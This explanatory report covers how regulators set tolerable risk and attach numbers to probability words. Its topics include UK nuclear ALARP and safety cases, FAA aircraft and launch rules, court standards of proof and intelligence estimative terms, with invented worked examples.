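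The lower numbers were supposed to be even less binding, since inspectors are meant to use them only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. Fingleton found that operators and inspectors had come to treat them as goals that a plant should reach, as the word "objective" suggests. He objected most to the figure of 0.02 millisieverts, because the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. That comparison shows that the dose is small, but it doesn't settle how much an operator may add to what people already receive. Operators can control what they release, unlike natural radiation, which people can do little about. His stronger argument is that spending money to reduce such doses further improves safety very little.

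Fingleton wanted the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, and to direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless it had strong reasons not to. British regulators have so far treated whether a risk is broadly acceptable and whether it is ALARP as separate questions, and this would have joined them. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised an independent panel to clarify the terms, but left the legal dose limits and the assumption about small doses unchanged. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings when it published its consultation on the new principles on 27 July.

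ONR had already proposed raising the lower figure for people off the site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. It justified the change by citing the doses that occur around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured. On the usual assumption of 5% per sievert, however, 0.1 millisieverts corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million a year, five times HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk. ONR kept the boundary of 1 in a million for deaths from accidents, so if it adopts the draft unchanged, inspectors will stop pursuing a routine radiation risk at a level five times higher than for an accident risk. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

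### An ALARP decision in numbers

In this invented example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a gas release that would kill 20 people living nearby. For £500,000, the owner could install an automatic shut-off system that would reduce the chance to 1 in 50,000. The plant will run for another 30 years.

The value of a life is real, or close to it. Fingleton describes a figure of £300,000 as one sixth of what the Treasury uses, which implies about £1.8 million. The expected number of deaths avoided over the life of the plant is

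(0.0001 − 0.00002) × 20 × 30 = 0.048,

and the benefit is

0.048 × £1.8 million = £86,400.

The system costs about 5.8 times the benefit. The law sets no threshold for gross disproportion, but ONR cites factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. He suggested up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher risks to the public. If the plant's neighbours face a risk close to the unacceptable region, the owner should be willing to spend up to ten times the benefit, or £864,000, and has to buy the system. If their risk is low, the owner need spend no more than twice the benefit, or £172,800, and can refuse. Fingleton reports a similar practice in the nuclear industry, with a factor of ten at the basic safety level and one at the objective.

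So far the calculation counts only deaths. ONR says that operators should usually also count the cost of cleaning up and other harm outside the site. If the gas release would cause £200 million of such damage (another invented figure), the system prevents an expected

0.00008 × 30 × £200 million = £480,000

of damage. The total benefit rises to £566,400, more than the system costs, and the owner should install it whatever the factor.

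The result also depends on the accident frequency, which is usually the least certain input. If the true chance of a gas release is 1 in 100,000 a year and the system still prevents four fifths of releases, the total benefit falls to about £57,000 and the cost is almost nine times that. An owner could reach either answer by choosing an optimistic or pessimistic estimate, so ONR wants to see how the result changes with the inputs. The example leaves out discounting, which would reduce the value of preventing accidents in later years.

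ONR does not let operators rely on such a calculation alone. An operator can use it to support an argument, but not to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, or to reject good practice without an alternative that is at least as safe. Most ALARP arguments in the nuclear industry contain no cost-benefit analysis. Fingleton thinks this is a mistake, because an operator without numbers finds it hard to resist an inspector's demand. He cites the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. The company added expensive air filters that, according to Fingleton, reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 millisievert, the filters lower the risk to an exposed person by about 5 in a billion a year. At £1.8 million a life, that reduction is worth about a penny per person per year.

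In another case, inspectors questioned the position of the same reactor's fuel pool, because an existing British plant limited how high operators could lift fuel. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. Fingleton also mentions a success: the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million on a new building by arguing for less stringent protection against earthquakes. These cases show that the system can produce poor decisions, but Fingleton's taskforce was looking for ways to build faster and more cheaply. A fair assessment of the inspectors' caution would also have to count the accidents that their stubbornness prevented, which are much harder to find.

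He recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, taking into account the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm and whether the precaution would prevent a desirable activity. In the invented example, if only deaths count, an owner might refuse a £150,000 device under this test, although the present test would require it even at a factor of two. The UK government accepted the recommendation in principle but was more cautious. In March 2026 it said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and promised to consult first on whether the change would maintain the protection of workers and the public.

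### What the regulator does with a safety case

Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence from the regulator, ONR. Each licence carries 36 standard conditions, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) explains. ONR's inspectors assess the safety case that these conditions require by reading a sample of it, chosen according to the risk. They look for evidence that the operator considered all the foreseeable risks, compared its precautions with good practice, and explained why it rejected further improvements. Another condition requires the operator to review the safety case periodically as the plant ages and knowledge improves. Even after a favourable assessment, the operator remains responsible for safety and can't pass that responsibility to its contractors or to ONR.

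The 2026 draft adds that a safety case should set out its weaknesses as well as its strengths, and that the operator should make cautious assumptions where knowledge is poor. The operator should also tell the reader if artificial intelligence substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR warns that a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, because people still have to carry out what it requires.

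Offshore oil and gas operators write safety cases too, and Feakins and colleagues list healthcare, self-driving vehicles and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted them. Inspectors use the same three regions of risk at chemical sites with major hazards, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers the major-accident regulations.

### Safety on paper

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its writers already believed. Feakins and colleagues apply it to documents that rubber-stamp a system instead of helping to make it safer. Length is one symptom. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* says that offshore safety cases run to 400 to 800 pages and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Operators are also reluctant to revise such documents,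 because a revision reopens questions they had settled with the regulator.

Fingleton blames both regulators and operators for the excess. Regulators often say that an argument is not good enough but are unwilling to say what would be. Operators then add another precaution or analysis because they expect this to be cheaper than arguing with the regulator. Their contractors do the same, guessing at what inspectors might want. The burden of proof encourages this, because an operator that has to show it did enough has good reason to write down everything it did, whether or not the people running the plant need to know.

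Some critics would do without safety cases. Feakins and colleagues discuss one, the AI alignment researcher Greenblatt, who argues that writing a safety case harms developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that his complaint applies to cases written only at the end. Their reply is persuasive as a description of good practice, but less helpful to a regulator, who may receive a finished document and be unable to tell whether the argument shaped the design or was written afterwards.

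Another suggestion was to replace the safety case with a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this, so they are surprised that Clymer and colleagues, in one of the two papers that brought safety cases to frontier AI, recommended reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. A second document that argues against the system would still address the tendency to collect only favourable evidence. An independent reviewer could also address it without a second document, and in its draft, ONR asks operators to write their safety cases so that such a reviewer can challenge them.

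British nuclear regulators have chosen to keep safety cases and make them simpler. In June 2026, ONR announced a single guide for inspectors to replace two older ones, and said it wanted safety cases to become practical documents for operators again (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). But a document short enough for a control room may leave out the evidence inspectors have to judge. The 2026 draft describes the usual solution, which is a short top document that sets out the main safety claims, with the detailed arguments and evidence in separate documents underneath.

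## How do aviation, space and engineering standards turn words into numbers?

Before an airliner can be certified in the United States, its manufacturer must show that any system failure that could destroy it is "extremely improbable". The phrase comes from section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers the equipment and systems of large passenger aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a value for each probability word in the rule, whereas the US nuclear regulator has avoided defining "adequate protection". The FAA's value for "extremely improbable" is one in a billion per flight hour.

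### Severity classes and probability words

The manufacturer first lists what could go wrong with each system, such as a loss of all hydraulic power, and sorts these "failure conditions" by their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, describes five classes. A failure with no safety effect, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no probability requirement. A minor failure might force the crew to change the flight plan. A major one significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and may injure passengers. A hazardous one leaves the crew too overloaded to be relied on, or kills or seriously injures a small number of people other than the flight crew. A catastrophic one causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

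Failures with worse effects have to be rarer. The last column of the table applies the FAA's values to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours.

| Severity | Permitted likelihood | Highest value per flight hour | Expected occurrences in the fleet at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | probable | 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Major | remote | 1 in 100,000 | 600 |
| Hazardous | extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | 6 |
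| Catastrophic | extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | 0.06 |

The terms also have definitions without numbers. An extremely remote failure may occur a few times in the total operational life of all aircraft of a type, while an extremely improbable one is "not anticipated to occur" in that time. For the invented fleet, these definitions agree well with the numerical ones, since six occurrences is a few and 0.06 expected occurrences means about a 6% chance that the failure ever happens. But if the manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft instead of 1,000, that chance rises to about 26%, which is harder to describe as not anticipated. An aircraft type that sells very well may therefore need a failure probability below one in a billion to meet the verbal definition.

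The words take priority over the numbers, which are only guidance. The FAA states that its guide does not have the force of law, and that a design which meets the values provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't make it "extremely improbable". The values are also approximate, because data on component failure rates are seldom precise. A manufacturer may exceed the figure for a catastrophic failure by a factor of three and still comply. For simple, conventional systems with a good service record, engineers may not need to calculate a probability.

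Section 25.1309 also bans any catastrophic failure condition that results from a single failure. The manufacturer has to assume that any part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft to survive that failure. The FAA allows an exception if any knowledgeable person would conclude that the failure would not occur, but manufacturers can't make that argument by calculating that the failure is very improbable.

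Each step in severity changes the permitted frequency by a factor of 100, so the classification matters a lot. The FAA interprets "multiple" deaths as two or more, so a failure that kills one passenger may count as hazardous, while one that kills two is catastrophic. Canada's aviation regulator argued that any death should make a failure catastrophic. In *System Safety Assessments*, the notice announcing the 2024 revision of the rule, the FAA (2024) rejected this as inconsistent with its long-standing practice and European guidance.

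The unit matters too. Suppose a failure is dangerous only during landing and the average flight lasts eight hours. A manufacturer that spread the risk over the whole flight could accept a probability of eight in a billion per landing and still report one in a billion per hour. The FAA prevents this by applying the figure to each flight when a failure matters only in certain phases, so the limit here is one in a billion per landing.

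### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. According to the history in the FAA guide, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. The rate for system failures was therefore

0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million per flight hour. The Concorde standard applied this figure to all catastrophic failure conditions combined. Proving that the total was low enough would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They decided to assume that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and to give each an equal share:

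0.0000001 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. This became part of the general British requirements for aircraft. The US rule had contained safety criteria for systems since 1970, but the FAA first assigned numbers to its probability words in 1982, in *System Design Analysis*, and took them largely from the British.

Only the first of the three inputs is an accident rate. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made certification manageable. If an airliner had 500 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, together they would cause an accident every two million hours, which is half the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the regulators started with. Most failure conditions on a real aircraft may be well below the limit, but a manufacturer that checks each one separately doesn't have to calculate their combined probability.

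The FAA has kept these values because aircraft designed with them, along with fail-safe methods and engineering judgement, have had an acceptable safety record. It says that the values are not accident-rate goals. The record is good evidence for the whole method, but it can't show how much the numbers contributed, since manufacturers had to provide backups as well. It also doesn't confirm the figure for any particular failure, which is far too small to measure in flight tests before certification.

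The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators also plan to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. The figure assumes 100 failure conditions, an estimate made for a typical large aircraft. If an electric air taxi had only 20, the same figure would limit their combined rate to 1 in 50 million, five times stricter than the original total.

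### What the 2024 revision changed

In August 2024 the FAA put its definitions of "remote", "extremely remote" and "extremely improbable" into its regulations, but left the probability values per flight hour in guidance. The manufacturers Bombardier and Garmin preferred to keep the definitions in guidance too, where the agency could change them more easily. The FAA refused because the revised rules depended on these terms. It also added hazardous failures as a separate class, which European regulators already had.

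The FAA warned that its new definition of an extremely remote failure condition does not apply to two older sections of the regulations, one of them about thrust reversers. In those sections, "extremely remote" meant what "extremely improbable" means today. An engineer who missed the warning could accept a failure probability 100 times too high.

The most important changes concern latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. For example, a backup valve might jam and go unnoticed for months because the main valve still works. Under the old rule, a manufacturer could reach one in a billion per hour by multiplying a 1 in 10 chance that the backup had already failed by a 1 in 100 million chance per hour that the main valve would fail. The calculation would meet the guideline even though, on one aircraft in ten, the failure of the main valve alone would cause a disaster.

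The revised rule prevents this by limiting both parts of the calculation. It applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that making the system more fault-tolerant would be impractical. The combined probability of the latent failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once a latent failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be "remote", which the guidance puts at 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.

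In practice, a manufacturer can control latent failures through inspections. If a backup valve jams once in a million hours on average and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has jammed reaches about 1 in 1,000 just before a check. The main valve may then fail no more than once in a million hours:

0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001.

The 1 in 1,000 limit binds manufacturers because it is in the text of section 25.1309. The better-known figure of one in a billion does not appear there. The FAA had proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Garmin objected that this would be burdensome for failures that are dangerous only in combination with several others. The final rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such failures "as far as practical", or else to minimise how long they can remain undetected.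 Applying the 1 in 1,000 limit more widely remains one way to comply. Manufacturers therefore face both a numerical limit and a duty that resembles ALARP.

### Why software gets no failure probability

A manufacturer can count how often a pump fails in service and use the result to estimate how often two pumps will fail on the same flight. Software does not wear out, but a program that contains a mistake can go wrong whenever the aircraft meets the conditions that expose the mistake, and every copy has the same one. The FAA calls such mistakes "errors" and distinguishes them from failures, which they can cause.

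Shared errors make backups less valuable than they appear. Imagine an aircraft with three flight computers, each of which breaks down once in 1,000 hours. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same hour is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001.

But if all three computers run the same program, and an error in it disables them all once in a million hours, the true rate is about a thousand times higher. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If that single failure would be catastrophic, the design is unacceptable whatever the calculated probability.

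Manufacturers used to find errors by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can if the system is simple. Complex software can have too many states to test them all. In 1998 an advisory group warned the FAA that techniques for analysing conventional systems might not be adequate for highly integrated electronics and software. The alternative to exhaustive testing is "development assurance", which means planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and its implementation. For example, engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct, and then that the finished system meets them.

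In this approach, the severity of a possible malfunction determines how rigorous the work has to be, instead of setting a permitted failure rate. Software that could cause a catastrophe needs more thorough checking than software that could only add slightly to the crew's workload. The FAA accepts the industry standard DO-178 as guidance for software, and other standards for electronic hardware and whole aircraft.

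An airliner's safety assessment therefore combines failure rates for hardware with a record of what the developers did to find mistakes in the software. The two can't be multiplied together, because careful development should reduce the number of software errors but doesn't show how many remain or how often they will matter. A figure of one in a billion calculated from component failure rates is thus an estimate for an aircraft whose software works as intended.

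Some physical failures have no permitted rate either. The FAA excludes jammed flight controls from its probability requirements because it considers their frequency impractical to calculate. Instead, the aircraft must be able to land safely with a jam, and any further failures that could prevent this must have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less. For some evacuation equipment, too many factors affect how an emergency will unfold, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

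### When a number depends on the pilot

Many failures are dangerous only if the crew responds badly, so the manufacturer has to predict what pilots will do. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so the manufacturer instead asks pilots and specialists in human behaviour whether a crew would recognise the problem and could deal with it without excessive workload. It may also test their answer in a simulator. If the answer is yes, the safety analysis can assume that the crew will respond correctly.

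The assumption about how the crew will respond can matter more than any failure rate in the analysis. In an invented example, a faulty sensor causes an automatic system to push an aircraft's nose down once in 100,000 flight hours. The manufacturer assumes that the crew will switch the system off within a few seconds, and so classifies the failure as major. The guideline allows a major failure once in 100,000 flight hours, so the design meets it.

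Now suppose that one crew in ten is confused by other alarms and responds too late. The aircraft would crash at a rate of

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or once in a million flight hours. This is 1,000 times the value for a catastrophic failure, and equal to the rate of severe accidents from all causes with which the British regulators began. The sensor is exactly as reliable as the manufacturer said. If the manufacturer had classified the failure as catastrophic, it would also have had to redesign the system, because a single sensor could not be allowed to cause a crash at any frequency.

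The FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not to use pilot action as a substitute for good design. Its 2024 guide also follows a 2020 instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, similarly recommended to the FAA that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions and data behind safety assessments of new technology, and include a suitable margin of caution.

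Better documentation can help reviewers find a weak assumption, but it can't help them determine whether one crew in ten or one in a thousand would respond too late. If the manufacturer can't validate an assumption that determines whether a failure is acceptable, the FAA recommends making the analysis or the design more cautious, or showing that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong. In the example, no plausible estimate of pilot performance would make the design acceptable, because the crash rate would be ten times too high even if only one crew in 1,000 responded too late.

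### Limits for rocket launches

For rockets, the FAA limits the expected number of public casualties. Under the current rule, *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, an operator may begin a launch "only if" all risks to the public meet the criteria. For an orbital launch, the criteria apply from liftoff until the vehicle enters orbit. An operator therefore may not launch if the calculated risk exceeds the limit, whereas a manufacturer whose calculation misses the aviation guideline may still argue that its design complies in another way.

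An earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allowed an average of no more than 0.00003 casualties per launch from falling debris, not counting people in ships and aircraft. An operator exactly at that limit would average one casualty in about 33,000 launches.

That version treated each hazard separately. If three hazards each had a limit of 0.00003, a launch could expose the public to a total risk of 0.00009 without exceeding any of them. In 2016 the FAA began requiring operators to add up the risks from three hazards and compare the total with one limit. It also gave launch and re-entry separate limits, so an operator can't offset a dangerous re-entry with an especially safe launch.

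A small accident and a much less likely disaster can have the same expected number of casualties. A launch with a 3 in 100,000 chance of one casualty has an expected number of 0.00003, and so does a launch with a 3 in 100 million chance of 1,000 casualties. The launch rule also requires protection against severe accidents, and the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes one way to comply. ONR's separate measure for large nuclear accidents serves the same purpose.

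### Launching nuclear material

Some spacecraft carry radioactive material for heat or electricity, and an accident during launch could expose people on the ground. The White House's *Presidential Memorandum on Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019) pairs words with probability limits for such accidents. An accident that gives any member of the public a dose between 25 millirem and 5 rem (0.25 to 50 millisieverts) should be "unlikely", with a probability of no more than 1 in 100. For doses from 5 to 25 rem, the maximum probability is 1 in 10,000, according to the American Institute of Physics. The news site AzVision reports that the memorandum calls an accident in this higher range "extremely unlikely".

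These words resemble the FAA's but stand for very different probabilities. At the FAA's value, a catastrophic failure on a ten-hour flight has a probability of 1 in 100 million. An "extremely unlikely" spacecraft accident can be 10,000 times more probable. Much of the gap makes sense because the harms differ. At the 5% per sievert that British regulators assume, a dose of 25 rem adds about 1.25 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, whereas a catastrophic aircraft failure kills several people at once.

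The dose guidelines are precise but weak requirements. The White House told mission planners and those who authorise launches that they "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" that missions meet them. A planner whose mission does not meet a guideline can argue that meeting it was not appropriate.

Other numbers in the memorandum determine how much scrutiny a mission gets. A mission belongs in Tier II, and needs an additional safety review, if the chance of an accident that exposes somebody to between 5 and 25 rem is at least 1 in a million. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* explains that large amounts of radioactive material can also put a mission in that tier. The White House assigns a mission to Tier III if the chance of a dose above 25 rem is at least 1 in a million. Tier III launches need the President's authorisation,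 though AIP says the director of the White House science office can give it for non-defence missions.

A mission can meet the guidelines and still face the extra review. For example, a 1 in 50,000 chance of exposing somebody to 10 rem is one-fifth of the guideline, but 20 times the threshold for Tier II. If the possible dose were 30 rem at the same probability, the decision would go to the President or the science director. A launch above the threshold isn't prohibited, but a senior official becomes responsible for accepting the risk.

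### The standards compared

In this table, a number binds if exceeding it breaks a rule or triggers a required procedure.

| Standard | Words | Number | Unit | Does the number bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems, major failure | remote | 1 in 100,000 | per flight hour, on average | No, only the word binds |
| Airliner systems, hazardous failure | extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | per flight hour, on average | No, only the word binds |
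| Airliner systems, catastrophic failure | extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | per flight hour, on average | No, only the word and the ban on single failures bind |
| Latent failures, where two failures would be catastrophic | none | 1 in 1,000 | combined probability of the latent failures | Yes |
| Further failures after a flight control jam | none | 1 in 1,000 | combined probability, given the jam | Yes |
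| Aircraft software under DO-178 | severity of a malfunction | none | level of rigour | There is no number |
| Rocket launch, earlier rule for debris | none | 0.00003 | expected casualties per launch | Yes, while that version was in force |
| Space nuclear launch, 25 millirem to 5 rem | unlikely | 1 in 100 | per mission | No |
| Space nuclear launch, 5 to 25 rem | extremely unlikely | 1 in 10,000 | per mission | No |
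| Space nuclear launch, threshold for Tier II or III | none | 1 in a million | per mission, for the doses in each tier | Yes, for the level of review and who authorises the launch |

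## What do courts and readers take probability words to mean?

The FAA publishes a numerical value for "remote", so an aircraft manufacturer can look up what the word means. Most probability words in law have no such value, so either a judge has to decide what the word requires or each reader supplies their own number, and those numbers differ a lot.

### "Significant risk" and "ample margin of safety"

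Benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukaemia. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe without clear proof, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

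The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in 1980. Justice Stevens wrote that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk, and that OSHA must find a "significant" risk before it regulates. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it.

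The two numbers are a factor of a million apart, but one is the risk from a single drink and the other is the risk from a habit. A person who took five such drinks a day for 70 years would take about 128,000, for a total risk of about 1 in 8,000. Over a lifetime, then, Stevens's example of a trivial risk is only about eight times smaller than his example of a serious one.

The choice of period mattered for benzene too. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. For each worker, that is a risk of 1 in 90,000 a year, far below Stevens's figure of one in a thousand, but over a 45-year career it is 1 in 2,000, or half his figure. OSHA refused to rely on the estimate. It cited a study of about 600 people with higher exposures, which found seven more leukaemia deaths over 25 years than would normally be expected. But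 OSHA never explained whether two deaths every six years would be significant. It came closest when it said that the benefits of the new limit were "likely" to be "appreciable", which Stevens held was not enough.

Stevens also did not make his illustration a rule. He wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability. It did have to show that the risk was more likely than not to be significant, which requires only slightly more than 50% confidence. But OSHA carried the burden of proof, whereas in a safety case the operator does. Only three of the nine justices, including Stevens, supported the part of the opinion that contains the two numbers, so the numbers have less authority than their fame suggests.

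Other laws set different tests. In a case summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), industry tried to use the benzene ruling against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The court held that the EPA could recommend a zero level for carcinogens in drinking water without first finding a significant risk, because the agency was acting under a different statute.

The Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to levels that provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". In 1976 the agency limited emissions of vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastics, to what the best available technology could achieve. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, and that the limit would cut this by about 95%. That leaves at most one case a year, or a risk of about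 1 in 66,000 for a neighbour over 70 years. The EPA did not say whether it considered this safe.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected an environmental group's argument that the EPA had to ban all emissions because no level was known to be harmless. The court reasoned that banning every such pollutant would have closed whole industries, and Congress had shown no sign of wanting that. The court also rejected the EPA's method. The agency's lawyer had said that it could permit 99 parts per million of a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 if going lower would cost far too much.

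The court prescribed two steps instead. The EPA must first decide what risk is acceptable by considering only health. It may then set a lower limit to provide the ample margin, and at this step it may consider cost and feasibility. The margin allows for what scientists don't know. They had estimated the risk of low doses from people exposed to high ones, assuming that risk falls in a straight line as the dose falls. The judges observed that such a line shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge". The same court made a similar distinction for nuclear plants that year.

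The judges left the EPA to set the numbers. For benzene, the next carcinogen it considered, the EPA proposed four values for an acceptable risk, with separate values for sources such as storage tanks and chemical plant vents (Travis, 1988). The head of the EPA said these values would be of little use under other laws. Travis disagreed and wanted a threshold that accounted for the size of the exposed population and could be used elsewhere.

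### What judges mean by proof

Courts also use words for how sure they must be of a fact. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York, had to decide how strong the proof must be that a convicted man belonged to organised crime, a finding that would lengthen his sentence. His opinion includes a survey that asked the ten judges of his district to express four standards of proof as percentages.

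| Standard of proof | Weinstein's suggestion | Answers in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | just over 50% | just over 50% to 51% |
| Clear and convincing | above 70% | 60% to 75% |
| Clear, unequivocal and convincing | above 80% | 65% to 90% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 95% or more | 76% to 95% |

One judge said he could not put a number on any standard above a preponderance, and another called the two middle standards elusive and unhelpful. A third gave 90% for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" but only 85% for "beyond a reasonable doubt", which the law treats as the strictest standard. Weinstein chose "clear, unequivocal and convincing" for the case before him.

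The disagreement looks worse when expressed as doubt. A judge with a threshold of 76% will convict someone who has a 24% chance of being innocent, nearly five times the doubt that a judge with a threshold of 95% will accept. Weinstein connected such thresholds to the old question of how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent person. If the threshold is *p*, the implied number is

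*p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

At 76% it is about 3, and at 95% it is 19. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said ten, which corresponds to about 91%.

Surveys suggest that the average probability judges assign to "beyond a reasonable doubt" has stayed near 90% since about 1970. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (*Judicature*, 2016) surveyed 124 judges at training conferences between 2007 and 2012 and found an average of 90.1%, compared with about 89% and 90% in surveys published around 1970 and in 1982. Individual answers varied, however. In the oldest of these surveys, discussed in Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), about a third of the judges said 100%, although American juries are often told that the prosecution does not have to prove guilt to a mathematical certainty.

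The 124 judges disagreed far more about the standards that govern police work. For "reasonable articulable suspicion", which an officer needs to stop and frisk someone, their answers averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points. For "probable cause", which justifies an arrest, the average was 49.7%. That is close to the 54.4% they gave for a preponderance of the evidence, although probable cause is supposed to be clearly easier to show in law. The sample was not random, but judges who attend training are probably no more confused than those who don't.

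In 2004 such a survey helped to decide a case in Washington. A woman had identified one of the young men who robbed her and rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports that an appeals court overturned the guilty finding, partly because Simon and Mahan had found that few judges, if any, would accept 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". His objection has some merit here, because a witness's feeling of certainty is not the probability that she is right.

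The journal article also describes experiments that tested whether numbers change verdicts. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) ran mock criminal trials with students. Changing the legal definition of the burden of proof made no difference to the verdicts, but when they expressed the burden as 51%, 71% or 91%, the higher figures produced more acquittals. An earlier experiment by Kerr and colleagues (1976), with 645 students, did find that wording mattered, as mock jurors convicted least often when told that essentially any doubt counted as reasonable. Wording can evidently affect verdicts when the terms differ as plainly as "any doubt" and "substantial doubt", but the law's own terms, such as "convincing" and "unequivocal and convincing", differ much less.

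### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower.

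Kent then asked the other members of the board what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed on the wording, but their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. This troubled him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in a series, and he wondered whether the board had spent months agreeing on wording that its members understood differently.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table matching expressions to odds. They first tried to attach odds to 11 expressions, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They started again from the numbers and kept five grades: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved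 "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct" before it.

Kent himself had trouble sticking to the table. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which stood for about 30%, but a note to readers on the same chart put "unlikely" at about one in four. The agencies never formally adopted the table, and Kent gave up hope of printing it at the back of every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which intelligence readers and writers generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but disagreed considerably about other terms.

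Congress took up the problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken October 2002 estimate that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate contained unexplained statements of confidence. A 2004 law required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and revised them in January 2015.

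ODNI's *ICD 203* requires analysts to express probabilities with terms from one of two sets. The percentages below come from a secondary source, *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026).

| One set of terms | The other set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1% to 5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20% to 45% |
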